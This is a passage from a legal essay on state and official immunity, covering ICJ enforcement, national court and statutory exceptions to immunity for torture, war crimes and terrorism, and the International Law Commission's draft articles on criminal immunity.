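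Even without these obstacles, the clause would rarely be useful. Governments seldom write down an agreement to commit torture or genocide, and two governments that did so would not want to challenge it. The 1989 oil treaty in *East Timor* was a more realistic candidate for a challenge, since Portugal said that it violated the right of self-determination. But Indonesia was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and Portugal did not join until 2004. Several states that are parties, including China and Russia, have made reservations rejecting Article 66.

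### When a state ignores the judgment

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in a case to which it is a party. If a state does not carry out a judgment, the other party may go to the Security Council, which may make recommendations or decide on measures "if it deems necessary" but has no duty to act. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

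Nicaragua tested this procedure against a permanent member. In June 1986 the Court held by twelve votes to three that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, including by laying mines in or near its ports, and owed reparation. In October 1986 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution calling for full compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The UN General Assembly then urged compliance in a non-binding resolution. The United States never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case.

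The veto can also protect a permanent member's allies. The Security Council has never used its power under Article 94 to enforce a judgment, according to *Justice Without Consequences?* (2026), a Jewish Exponent editorial on the Myanmar case. States still comply with many judgments, as Senegal eventually did over Habré. But a government that has committed genocide has much stronger reasons to resist than one that has lost a border dispute and may want the matter settled.

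Myanmar's government called the 2026 judgment unfair and pointed out that six judges had disagreed. The country's president, Min Aung Hlaing, commanded the armed forces during the 2017 operation. The Security Council scheduled a private meeting on the judgment for 7 December at Britain's request. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, expected China and Russia to block any attempt to enforce it, according to Arab News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). He thought The Gambia might turn to the General Assembly, which can call on Myanmar to comply but cannot compel it. Individual governments can also apply pressure, as Britain did when it expelled Myanmar's defence attaché after the ruling.

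## Exceptions to immunity made by national courts and legislatures

Since the 2012 judgment in *Germany v. Italy*, courts in Italy, South Korea, Brazil and Ukraine have refused immunity to foreign states for wartime acts. Canada has joined the United States in removing immunity from governments that it lists as supporters of terrorism, and the UK Supreme Court has allowed a claim over spyware that a foreign state allegedly operated from abroad. Most of these exceptions rest on a constitution, a terrorism list or the place of the injury, and very few on the argument that a peremptory norm outranks immunity. The legal basis determines which victims can sue and whether other states have grounds to follow.

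### A constitutional right to a court

Italy at first complied with the ICJ's judgment. Its highest ordinary court began to recognise Germany's immunity again, and in January 2013 parliament required judges to decline any case that the ICJ had ruled was outside their jurisdiction. A court in Florence had three such cases, including one brought by a man whom German forces had seized in June 1944 and deported to the Mauthausen concentration camp. The judge asked Italy's Constitutional Court whether he had to dismiss them.

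The Constitutional Court answered on 22 October 2014, in a ruling translated in Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014*. It accepted the ICJ's account of customary law and said that neither it nor any other national court could re-examine that account. But customary international law becomes Italian law only through Article 10 of the constitution, and the Court had held since 1979 that Article 10 does not admit rules that violate the constitution's fundamental principles. Italian lawyers call these principles counter-limits, and the Court also applies them to European Union law.

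Two such principles were at stake: Article 2, which protects inviolable human rights, and Article 24, which guarantees access to a court. A strong public interest can justify restricting access to a court, and the Constitutional Court had accepted state immunity on that ground before, but it found no such interest here. Germany and the ICJ had both acknowledged that the victims might have no other judicial remedy. The Constitutional Court also reasoned that immunity protects the functions of government, and that these do not include deportation and massacre. It concluded that immunity from claims over war crimes and crimes against humanity "has not entered the Italian legal order". It struck down the 2013 provision, along with the part of a 1957 statute that obliged Italian courts to obey this ICJ judgment.

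The Constitutional Court mentioned peremptory norms when summarising the arguments but did not use them in its own reasoning. It did not need them, because in Italian law the fundamental principles of the constitution outrank incorporated customary international law. The ruling is therefore secure within Italy, but its position in international law is weak because a state cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach of that law. The judges said that their ruling had effect "in the domestic legal order only", although they hoped it would help international law to develop. Their reasoning is also awkward in that they accepted the ICJ's view that the crimes were sovereign acts covered by immunity, but then found no reason to respect that immunity because the crimes were not a proper use of sovereign power.

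The ruling revived claims against Germany, which later counted at least 25 new cases. Some claimants who had already won moved to seize German property in Rome. On 29 April 2022 Germany brought its second case at the ICJ and asked for an urgent order to stop the property from being sold. The next day the Italian government issued a decree that created a compensation fund for victims of the Third Reich and ended all enforcement proceedings against Germany over these crimes. Italy finances the whole fund, and its parliament allocated about €61 million for 2023 to 2026. Victims could still sue Germany for a limited time to establish what they were owed, but they had to collect the money from the Italian treasury.

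The decree ended enforcement proceedings brought by, among others, the heirs of a man whom German forces had mistreated. The heirs objected that they had lost their hold on German property before anyone knew how the fund would work, or whether it would pay in full. According to the Constitutional Court's second ruling, *Sentenza 159/2023* (2023), the ministries adopted the payment rules only on 28 June 2023, and the government filed them with the Court the day before the hearing. The government's lawyers argued that the fund was better for victims than seizure, since most property of a foreign state is immune and a forced sale may raise little.

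The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in July 2023. Its press release explained that the fund would make up for the loss of enforcement by paying the full sums awarded in final judgments, and that Italy had to respect the 1961 agreement in which it had promised to cover Germany's losses (Corte costituzionale, 2023). According to *Sentenza n. 159 del 2023* (2023), a note in the law journal *Nomos*, the judges called the scheme "virtuous" although "onerous" for Italy. Biondo thinks the Court failed to keep the promise it had made to victims in 2014.

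The fund resolved the problem of German property but not the dispute over immunity. The Constitutional Court did not overrule its 2014 judgment, so Italian courts may still try claims against Germany in breach of the ICJ's 2012 judgment. Facchinetti (2024), in *Immunità dalle misure di esecuzione, Fondo di ristoro per le vittime*, considers this the most important open question. Germany withdrew its request for an urgent order within days of the decree, but its case was still pending at the end of 2026.

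The fund also left out the Greek claimants from Distomo, whose judgment Italian courts had declared enforceable. The Italian government argued that the 1961 agreement concerned Italians and that Italian money should go to them. The decree appeared to end the Greeks' enforcement proceedings and give them nothing in return. According to Castellaneta and Maciocchi, in *Foreign victims of the Third Reich can execute sentences on German property*, the Court of Cassation has since held that the decree ends enforcement only for people who can claim from the fund, so the Greeks may continue to pursue German commercial assets in Italy.

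### The gravity of the crime

The hierarchy argument won its clearest victory since *Ferrini* in a South Korean trial court. The claimants were "comfort women", the euphemism for women and girls whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. On 8 January 2021 the Seoul Central District Court ordered Japan to pay 100 million won, then about $91,000, to each of twelve claimants. The judges agreed that Japan's conduct was a sovereign act, but held that immunity does not protect a state from claims over systematic crimes against humanity that violate peremptory norms, particularly when the victims have no other remedy. They also relied on the right of access to a court in South Korea's constitution. Japan refused to take part and did not appeal, so the judgment became final.

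On 21 April 2021 other judges of the same court dismissed a parallel claim. They followed the ICJ's 2012 judgment and thought that a Korean court should not create a new exception on its own. They also gave weight to a December 2015 settlement, under which Japan had paid one billion yen into a foundation for the women, because they regarded it as another form of redress. The judges in January had thought the settlement insufficient to bar a claim.

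On 23 November 2023, the Seoul High Court reversed the April decision and awarded each claimant 200 million won. It concluded from immunity treaties, national statutes and recent foreign rulings that customary international law no longer gives a state immunity from claims over unlawful acts against people in the country of the court, even if the acts were sovereign. Agents had taken the women from Korea by force or deception, so at least part of the wrong had happened there. The court did not adopt the reasoning of the January 2021 decision.

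This is the territorial tort exception. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that it does not cover the acts of armed forces in an armed conflict, but left other cases open. The Korean cases are arguably different because Korea was a Japanese colony, not a battlefield, when the women were taken. But the Japanese military organised the system for its troops at war, and much of the abuse took place in China and Southeast Asia. A court could reasonably find that the ICJ's ruling on armed forces covered at least some of these claims. South Korea's Supreme Court has not considered the point, because Japan regards the proceedings as void and does not appeal.

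Brazil's Federal Supreme Court adopted the broadest rule in August 2021, when a majority held that foreign states have no immunity for unlawful acts that violate human rights. Some descendants of ten fishermen had brought the case. A German submarine killed the fishermen in July 1943 when it sank their boat, the *Changri-lá*, off the coast near Rio de Janeiro. The opinion relied heavily on Article 4 of the Brazilian constitution, which makes the prevalence of human rights a principle of the country's foreign relations. In 2012 the ICJ had cited an earlier Brazilian decision about the same sinking as evidence in Germany's favour.

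Brazil's rule ranks one norm above another, but as in Italy the higher norm is mainly constitutional. The rule also covers much more than violations of peremptory norms. A short unlawful detention or an unfair trial violates human rights, but neither is usually comparable to genocide or torture. The Brazilian judges later confined the rule to violations on Brazilian territory, which makes it much narrower in practice. Someone whom a foreign government tortured in a prison on its own territory still could not rely on it.

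### War on the soil of the forum

Ukraine's Supreme Court refused immunity in the situation where the ICJ had most clearly required it. A woman had sued Russia over her husband's death in the fighting in eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian statute required a foreign state's consent to be sued, and Ukrainian courts had previously asked the Russian embassy for that consent. On 14 April 2022, seven weeks after the full-scale invasion began, the Supreme Court held that Russia could no longer claim immunity and that its consent was unnecessary.

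The judges ruled this way partly because the injury had occurred in Ukraine and the claimant had no realistic prospect of justice in Russia. They also reasoned that immunity depends on states being equal and respecting each other's sovereignty. Russia had denied Ukraine that respect by attacking it and so, in their view, could not demand immunity in return. Other rulings followed in May 2022.

The Ukrainian argument is that immunity is a reciprocal arrangement, which an aggressor forfeits. It does not depend on the peremptory status of the prohibition of aggression. But Nazi Germany had also attacked and occupied its neighbours, and the ICJ still held that modern Germany was immune. The Ukrainian rulings are hard to reconcile with that judgment, since they also concern what a foreign army did during an armed conflict.

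Ukraine might have a better defence in the law of countermeasures, which allows an injured state to suspend some of its own obligations to make a wrongdoer stop and pay reparation. Ukraine could then deny Russia immunity without claiming that customary law had changed. But countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and a final judgment for damages is hard to reverse. Only the injured state, and perhaps states acting on its behalf, could use this defence, so it would not give victims a general right to sue.

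Few governments have endorsed the Ukrainian rulings as general law. Italy's courts had gone furthest in denying immunity for war crimes, but its government told the Constitutional Court in 2023 that the Ukrainian rulings did not reflect a new rule of customary international law.

### Lists of designated states

Congress created the US terrorism exception in 1996 and replaced it with a broader version in 2008. Under the exception, a foreign state can lose its immunity for torture, extrajudicial killing, hostage-taking or the sabotage of aircraft, or for giving material support to such acts, wherever in the world the injury occurs. The exception applies only if the State Department has designated the state as a sponsor of terrorism and either the victim or the claimant was an American national, a member of the US armed forces or someone working for the US government.

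The exception depends on a state's designation as well as its conduct. Iran has been on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1984, and American courts have awarded victims many billions of dollars against it. Saudi Arabia has never been on the list, so the exception would not have helped Scott Nelson, the hospital employee who alleged that Saudi police had tortured him. A state can also recover its immunity through a political settlement. Congress restored Libya's immunity in 2008 and most of Sudan's in 2020, after both had agreed to pay compensation.

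Canada adopted a similar law, the Justice for Victims of Terrorism Act, in March 2012, a few weeks after the ICJ's judgment. The Act removes a state's immunity for supporting terrorism if the cabinet has listed that state. The cabinet listed Iran and Syria that September.

The Ontario Superior Court extended this exception in *Haftlang v. Iran* (2026). Iran had recruited the claimant as a child soldier for its war with Iraq, and Iraqi forces had captured and imprisoned him. After his return, Iran detained and tortured him for years because he had criticised the regime. He escaped to Canada and became a citizen. Iran did not defend the case. The court held that "terrorist activity" can include a government's violence against its own people in its own country, and awarded 100 million Canadian dollars in compensation and another 100 million in punitive damages, according to Mondaq, a website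 that republishes law firms' articles.

Parts of Haftlang's claim failed for reasons unrelated to the gravity of what he suffered. The Canadian exception covers only acts since 1 January 1985, which excluded part of his time as a child soldier, and Iran was not responsible for what Iraq had done to him. The judge also distinguished terrorism from war crimes. A claimant must show that the state had a political, religious or ideological purpose, so an atrocity that soldiers commit to seize territory may fall outside the exception.

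Zahra Kazemi, a Canadian photographer, died in Iranian custody in 2003 after officials had tortured her. In *Kazemi Estate v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court accepted that the prohibition of torture is peremptory but held that Iran was immune from the claims of her estate and her son. The judges noted that parliament had made an exception for terrorism but not for torture, and declined to add one. Haftlang succeeded twelve years later because his lawyers could present torture as terrorism. The International Law Commission's eight examples of peremptory norms include the prohibition of torture but no norm on terrorism.

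Iran has asked the ICJ to rule on Canada's law. On 26 June 2023, Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The next day it sued Canada, whose own declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction was already in force. Canada added a notice requirement to its declaration two months later, too late to affect this case. *Iran v. Canada* was still pending at the end of 2026. Iran has a fairly strong argument under existing law because Canada's exception covers sovereign acts committed abroad. The ICJ found almost no support for such an exception in 2012, and hardly any other state has adopted a similar law since.

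Iran could not bring the same case against the United States, which has no declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ. It tried to use a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States, but in 2019 the ICJ held that the treaty did not cover its complaints about state immunity. Only the Canadian exception is before the Court, although the American one is older and far more costly.

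Courts elsewhere have not treated these exceptions as general law. In *Heiser v. Iran* (2019), Americans asked the English High Court to enforce US judgments over terrorist attacks in the Middle East. English law allows this only if an English court could have heard a comparable claim. According to a later UK Supreme Court judgment, the High Court judge found that in all but one of the cases every relevant act had occurred outside the United States, so the English exception for personal injury did not apply to those cases.

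### Acts carried out from a distance

The UK Supreme Court gave the most detailed recent ruling on the place of injury in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed are Bahraini opposition activists who live in Britain. They allege that from about September 2011 Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy, a program that can copy files, intercept messages and turn on a computer's camera and microphone. They say they suffered psychiatric injury when they learned of this in 2014. Bahrain's agents were probably outside Britain throughout, and the server that controlled the program was in Bahrain. No court has yet tried these allegations, and the judges assumed them to be true to decide whether Bahrain was immune.

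Under section 5 of Britain's State Immunity Act 1978, a state is not immune from claims for personal injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". In a case about spying on dissidents, both sides agreed that the spying was a sovereign act and that section 5 applies to such acts, but they disagreed about whether the foreign agent had to be in Britain. Article 11 of the 1972 European Convention on State Immunity, which the Act enabled Britain to join, requires this, but section 5 does not mention it.

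On 27 July 2026 Lord Lloyd-Jones, Lord Hamblen and Lady Simler held that Bahrain was not immune. They thought that Parliament must have left out the presence requirement deliberately, since it had Article 11 in front of it and could easily have copied the words. They held that an act in Britain can include one performed remotely or by automated means. When an agent abroad makes a computer in London copy its owner's files, part of the act, and not just its effect, happens in London. They saw no difference in the violation of British sovereignty between a bomb planted by agents in Britain and an attack there by a drone operated from abroad.

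Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows dissented. Lord Leggatt reasoned that people act where they are, so an agent who types a command in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the command switches on a computer's camera in London. He thought that "an act in the United Kingdom" therefore already requires the agent's presence, and that Parliament did not need to state that requirement separately. He also found no instance of a state denying immunity for the sovereign act of an agent who was outside its territory. In his view, the majority's reading of the Act put Britain in breach of both customary international law and the European Convention.

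The wording of section 5 can support either reading. The majority's result is easier to justify, because it would be strange for a state to lose its immunity if it sends a gunman but keep it if it sends a drone. But the dissent has the better evidence on custom, since the majority admitted that nobody had shown them a case in which a court exercised jurisdiction over a foreign state whose agent was elsewhere. American courts require the entire wrong to take place in the United States, and in *Kidane v. Ethiopia* (2017) a US appeals court held Ethiopia immune for that reason on very similar facts. The British majority answered that the US statute refers to "the" wrongful act, not "an" act, and that the American rule also depends on the statute's legislative history.

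The majority held only that Britain had a reasonable basis for thinking that customary international law contains a territorial tort exception for sovereign acts. They did not decide whether it does. They listed more statutes than the ICJ had considered in 2012. Fourteen countries now have an exception for injury or damage that does not distinguish sovereign acts from commercial ones. Four of them legislated after the 2012 judgment, Russia and Spain in 2015, Hungary in 2017 and China in 2023. China is the most surprising, since it criticised the draft of this rule at the UN in 1990 and until recently held that states were immune for everything they did. But Lord Leggatt pointed out that the laws of Russia, Spain and Japan expressly require the agent to be present in the country, and that nothing suggests the Chinese law covers acts from abroad.

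The majority did not rely on any peremptory norm. The claim is for harassment under an ordinary English statute, and secret surveillance, however intrusive, is not a recognised breach of a peremptory norm. The exception can therefore allow a claim for a lesser wrong when a claim for a graver one is barred. If Ana lived in London and Country B hacked her laptop after her return, she could sue Country B over any injury the hacking caused, but not over three weeks of torture in its prison. The Blavatnik School of Government, whose professor Philippa Webb represented the claimants, calls the ruling the first by a leading national court to deny a state immunity over spyware.

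The United States has gone further than Britain in removing immunity for terrorism. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act over President Obama's veto. The Act removes immunity for attacks in the United States even if the foreign state's own wrongful act took place abroad. It applies whether or not the State Department lists that state as a sponsor of terrorism. In August 2025 a federal judge in New York relied on the Act to let families of victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks continue their case against Saudi Arabia, which denies any involvement.

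### Property taken during a genocide

American law also has an exception for property "taken in violation of international law". No other country has a close equivalent. The exception requires a commercial link with the United States. In a claim against the foreign state itself, the property, or something exchanged for it, must be in the United States in connection with the state's commercial activity there.

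Survivors of the Holocaust in Hungary and their heirs sued the Hungarian state and its railway under the expropriation exception in the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which requires a commercial link between the United States and the seized property or anything exchanged for it. Hungarian officials had confiscated the belongings of Jews whom they deported to Auschwitz in 1944. The claimants alleged that Hungary sold the belongings, put the proceeds in its treasury, and decades later used money from that treasury for bond payments and other business in the United States. In *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. The Court reasoned that money loses its identity once a government mixes it with other revenue, and that if mixing alone sufficed, nearly every foreign state that does business in the United States would satisfy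 the requirement. It left open whether claimants could succeed by tracing particular funds more precisely.

In an earlier case, *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), the heirs of Jewish art dealers argued that the exception covered their claim because the Nazis had forced the dealers to sell a collection of medieval treasures as part of the genocide. The Supreme Court, again unanimously, held that the exception refers to the international law of property, which traditionally does not cover what a state takes from its own nationals. The Court declined to apply the law of genocide instead, because it feared that claimants could then use an exception about property to sue over human rights violations in general.

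Both rulings concern the meaning of a statute, not how a legislature ought to treat such claims. But they show that a norm's rank may do little to help a claim when the legislature has based an exception to immunity on something else. The claim in *Simon* failed because of the route that money had taken through a treasury, without anyone needing to dispute the genocide.

### Adversaries and the making of custom

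Critics object that these exceptions punish enemies and spare friends. The objection is strongest when an exception applies only to states the government has listed. A Saudi dissident with the same injuries as Haftlang could not sue Saudi Arabia under the Canadian terrorism exception, because Canada has not listed Saudi Arabia. Letting the cabinet decide which states have immunity is hard to reconcile with the equality of states. Such laws also let a government trade victims' claims for diplomatic concessions, as the United States did with Libya and Sudan.

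National exceptions to immunity also invite retaliation. Iranian law allows suits against states that deny Iran immunity, and in December 2023 a court in Tehran ordered the United States to pay nearly $50 billion over the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. China's 2023 statute allows its courts to give a foreign state only as much immunity as that state gives China. If every government kept its own list of states that could be sued, victims might gain little except judgments that no other country respected.

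Defenders of these exceptions reply that custom changes only when someone departs from it, so a rule that no court may test can never improve. The Italian and Belgian judges who first let suppliers sue foreign governments departed from what most states then took to be the law, as Italy's Constitutional Court recalled in 2014. The ICJ itself said in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a judgment the majority quoted in *Shehabi*, that a state's reliance on a new right may help to change custom if other states share the principle.

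I can't apply that reply to every departure equally, because a new right must be one that other states could use too.

 

The lists fail that test because neither the United States nor Canada claims that any government may remove another's immunity by putting it on a list, and neither would accept such treatment itself. The Italian Constitutional Court's 2014 ruling is also weak evidence. The court conceded that customary international law required immunity, so the ruling is not evidence that it believed international law allowed an exception.

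The Seoul High Court's 2023 ruling and the British ruling in *Shehabi* are easier to defend, because both rest on a rule that any state could apply to any other, friend or enemy, and that others could apply to the states that adopt it. If a court in São Paulo let a Brazilian sue Britain over hacking by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, Britain could hardly claim immunity on the ground that its agents were outside Brazil. The British government's response to such a claim would be better evidence of its view of the law than anything it said in *Shehabi*, where it was not the defendant.

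Exceptions to immunity also vary in how selective they are. Saudi Arabia, an American partner, is still defending the claims over the September 11 attacks. A legislature that wanted an exception for torture could reduce selectivity further by replacing the cabinet's list with a finding from an independent body, such as a UN commission of inquiry or an international court. It would then have to accept claims against its allies, which is probably why no legislature has done so.

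At the end of 2026, the case for a customary exception is strongest for injuries that a foreign state's agents cause in peacetime while in the court's country. It is weaker for acts carried out from abroad, and weaker still for the acts of armies at war, where the Ukrainian and Brazilian rulings conflict with the ICJ's. Victims of torture in a foreign prison, the subject of *Al-Adsani*, *Jones* and *Kazemi*, have gained almost nothing unless the state is on the American or Canadian list of states that support terrorism. They may lose the Canadian exception if the ICJ rules for Iran in *Iran v. Canada*.

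## Criminal proceedings against officials

Ana cannot sue Country B at home for torturing her in its prison, but if one of the officers who did it later visits Country A, the police there may be able to arrest him. In *Germany v. Italy*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not decide whether officials have immunity in criminal cases. National courts have been more willing to try foreign officials than to let victims sue foreign states over torture abroad. An official's protection depends on his post, whether he still holds it, and the crime.

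### Why a person is easier to try than a state

The judges at Nuremberg reasoned in 1946 that people, not "abstract entities", commit crimes against international law, so courts have to punish people to enforce it. A convicted official serves a prison sentence personally, whereas damages for a state's wrongs come out of public money. Treaties also support criminal trials much more clearly than civil claims. The Convention against Torture and the 1949 Geneva Conventions both require a state to prosecute or extradite certain suspects whom it finds on its territory.

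Governments can also control prosecutions more easily than lawsuits. Bimal Patel, the Indian member of the International Law Commission, listed some of these controls in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3729th meeting* (2026). In Britain and New Zealand the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution under the statutes on international crimes, and in Uganda the Director of Public Prosecutions must. German prosecutors may drop a case about crimes abroad if, for example, the suspect is not in Germany and they do not expect him to come. Patel saw these powers as a sign of caution about trying foreign officials. The powers may also explain why governments accept criminal jurisdiction at all, since a government can use them to stop an embarrassing case before it reaches a judge.

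Some states see little difference between trying an official and trying his government. The United Nations' *Reviewing International Law Commission's Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Debate State Officials' Immunity* summarises a 2024 debate in which the United Arab Emirates argued that prosecuting a state's agents circumvents the state's immunity. The House of Lords had used this reasoning in *Jones* to dismiss civil claims against Saudi officials. It has some force in criminal cases too, because a court that convicts a police chief of running a torture programme has in effect found that the state tortured people. But the conviction does not order the state to do anything or take any of its property.

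### A serving minister and a retired president

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an international arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for allegedly inciting attacks on Tutsis in speeches in 1998. Belgian law then allowed Belgian courts to try war crimes and crimes against humanity committed anywhere. Congo sued Belgium, and in *Arrest Warrant* (2002) the ICJ held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity, although nobody had arrested him.

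The Court reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel and negotiate for his country, and cannot do so if any country he visits may arrest him. It therefore made no difference whether he had acted officially or privately, or before or after taking office. The Court looked at national laws and judgments and found no exception in customary law for a serving foreign minister accused of war crimes or crimes against humanity.

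It added that immunity from trial is not the same as impunity, and listed four ways in which such a person might still face trial:

- His own country's courts can try him.
- His own government can waive his immunity.
- After he leaves office, a foreign court can try him for acts before or after his term, and for acts during it that he committed in a private capacity.
- An international criminal court can try him if it has jurisdiction.

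The first two depend on the government he served, which may have wanted the crimes committed. The third caused the most trouble because ministers who order massacres usually do so as ministers. If a foreign court can try a former minister only for private acts, it can seldom try him for the worst things he did. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal noted a growing view that serious international crimes cannot count as official acts, because they are not normal functions of a state. But the state could then try to deny responsibility for those crimes, and Judge Cançado Trindade's similar view has the same weakness.

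In March 1999, the House of Lords held by six to one in *Pinochet No. 3* that Augusto Pinochet, the former president of Chile, had no immunity from the remaining torture charges. London police had arrested him in October 1998 at Spain's request. The Lords had set aside an earlier ruling against him because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had undisclosed links with Amnesty International, which had joined the case.

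Most of the majority relied on the Convention against Torture, which covers only torture with official involvement. If acting in an official capacity also gave torturers functional immunity, almost everyone who could commit the crime would be immune abroad, and the Convention's duty to prosecute would hardly ever apply to foreign torturers. These judges concluded that states could not have agreed to both the duty and the immunity. Lord Goff dissented because he thought a state gives up immunity by treaty only if it does so expressly, and the Convention does not mention immunity.

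Lord Goff's objection is serious, because courts do not usually find that states have given up rights by implication. The majority's answer is still better, because his reading would leave the Convention with very little effect. The ICJ's remark in *Arrest Warrant* that treaties on jurisdiction do not affect immunity does not settle the matter, since that case was about a serving minister, and the Law Lords accepted that a serving head of state would have been immune.

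Their reliance on a treaty also limited the result. Britain, Chile and Spain had all been bound by the Convention only since late 1988, and torture abroad became a crime in English law that September. Most of the charges concerned earlier years, including those just after the 1973 coup, and were therefore excluded. The British government sent Pinochet home in March 2000 on grounds of ill health, and he died in 2006 without a conviction.

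If Countries A and B are parties to the Convention, prosecutors in Country A can use the same argument against the officer who tortured Ana and, once he has left office, the president who ordered it. The argument is harder to apply to crimes against humanity. No general treaty covers them, so prosecutors need an exception to immunity in customary law.

### A list of crimes

The International Law Commission has worked since 2007 on a set of articles about when one country's criminal courts must respect the immunity of another country's officials. The articles confine personal immunity to heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. The controversial provision, draft article 7, listed six crimes to which functional immunity would not apply: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance.

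The Commission normally adopts its texts by consensus, but van Alebeek notes in *The "International Crime" Exception in the ILC Draft Articles* that it put this article to a vote in 2017. Twenty-one members voted in favour, eight voted against, and one abstained.

Claudio Grossman, who took over the topic in 2023, proposed adding three crimes: aggression, slavery and the slave trade. Hua Deng criticises these additions in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026). The Commission had earlier left out aggression because a national court would first have to decide that a foreign state had committed an act of aggression, and because the crime is unusually political. Eighteen states questioned that choice, but in Deng's view neither they nor Grossman answered the Commission's reasons. Her criticism has merit. Nobody can commit the crime of aggression unless a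 state has committed aggression, so trying an official for it comes closer to trying the state than a trial for any other crime does. A judge can convict a soldier of murdering prisoners, for example, without deciding who started the war.

In written comments, only Sierra Leone proposed adding slavery and the slave trade to the list of crimes, citing their peremptory prohibition. The Commission had previously thought that crimes against humanity already covered slavery. Deng finds one proposal a poor basis for a new exception, and it is plainly weak evidence of state practice. But a list that included apartheid and omitted slavery would have been hard to explain to anyone who thought inclusion should depend on the gravity of the crime. The United Arab Emirates, which opposed the list, had pointed out this inconsistency.

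By 2026 the article had reached the Commission's second and final reading. Evgeny Zagaynov, the Russian member, asked for a vote, which took place on 28 April (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, who worked as Zagaynov's assistants, reports 23 votes in favour, four against and three abstentions. Only 12 of the 34 members of 2017 still sat on the Commission, so the opposition may have shrunk as much because of elections as because of persuasion.

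On 15 May the Commission adopted the full text of 17 articles without another vote on the exception, which is now article 6. The later articles are meant to prevent abuse. Fife, who chaired the committee that finished the drafting, explains them in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2026). A country that wants to prosecute a foreign official must first notify his government, unless this would jeopardise a confidential investigation or the proper conduct of the case. If it has taken him into custody, it must notify his government immediately. His government can then claim immunity for him or waive it. The prosecuting country decides whether immunity applies, and must take into account any information his government supplies.

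The committee also discussed whether a government that claims immunity for an official should thereby accept responsibility for what he did. The ICJ had suggested this in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France. Under such a rule, Country B could have protected its officers in Ana's case only by admitting that their acts were its own. The committee left the rule out of the articles because it raised unsettled questions and states would have had no chance to comment, but agreed that the commentary could address it.

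### Whether the article records law or makes it

The Commission's two tasks are to write down existing custom (codification) and to propose improvements (progressive development). A court can apply an article that codifies custom to any state, but an article that proposes an improvement binds nobody until states put it in a treaty or accept it in their practice.

Zagaynov thought that article 6 was clearly of the second kind. In 2025, by his count, three members of the Commission had described the exception as custom and at least ten had denied that it was. Of the 54 delegations that had discussed the article in the UN General Assembly's legal committee, eight called it custom, 15 said it was not, and 31 took no position. Although the count comes from an opponent, eight delegations would be hard to present as a general consensus.

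The 23 votes for Draft Article 7 in 2026 do not show that most of the Commission thought it reflected existing custom. In *Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7*, Oyarzábal (2026) said that he voted for the article because it struck the right balance between immunity and accountability. But he considered it a desirable development of the law, and he was not persuaded that state practice showed even the "discernible trend" that the Commission had claimed in 2022. His vote therefore cannot be counted as evidence of custom.

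Governments are also divided. Tal Mimran and Esther Halfon, in the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026), name Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Spain and Ukraine among the states that see the exceptions as existing or emerging custom. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States see them as neither. Germany, whose courts have tried several foreign officials, had doubts about the longer list of exceptions.

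The court decisions can be read in more than one way. Mathias Forteau, the French member of the Commission, pointed out that Grossman's report did not indicate whether the accused official's government had claimed immunity in any of the criminal cases it cited. In some of them the accused was absent, and in others the trial had not finished. If nobody raised immunity and the judges did not discuss it, a conviction is weak evidence of their view of the law.

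In January 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice examined immunity of its own accord in the case of a former Afghan army officer who had mistreated prisoners. It held that customary law did not protect a soldier of his rank from trial for war crimes. Patel tried to explain away older cases by arguing that the trials after the Second World War rested on Germany's surrender or on treaties about prisoners of war, and therefore on consent.

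Patel also wanted the Commission to count prosecutions that were never brought, because a prosecutor who declines to act may believe that the law forbids it. His example was a complaint in France against Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, which a prosecutor rejected by letter on grounds of immunity. His point about method is fair, and the letter is evidence. But most prosecutors who decline to pursue foreign officials give no reasons, and they may lack witnesses or fear diplomatic trouble. His other main example is much weaker. He called *Belgium v. Senegal* the best instance of a court upholding functional immunity, but in that case the ICJ ordered Senegal to prosecute Hissène Habré or extradite him, and Chad had told Belgium in 2002 that Habré no longer had any immunity.

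Two regional courts have given the opponents better support. In *Sassi and Benchellali v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted France's refusal to pursue American officials over the treatment of two men held at Guantánamo Bay. In a case against Côte d'Ivoire, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that the gravity of a crime does not by itself remove immunity. According to Mimran and Halfon, it considered instead whether immunity would in practice leave the official unpunished because his own country could not try him. Judge Yusuf had proposed a similar approach to state immunity in 2012.

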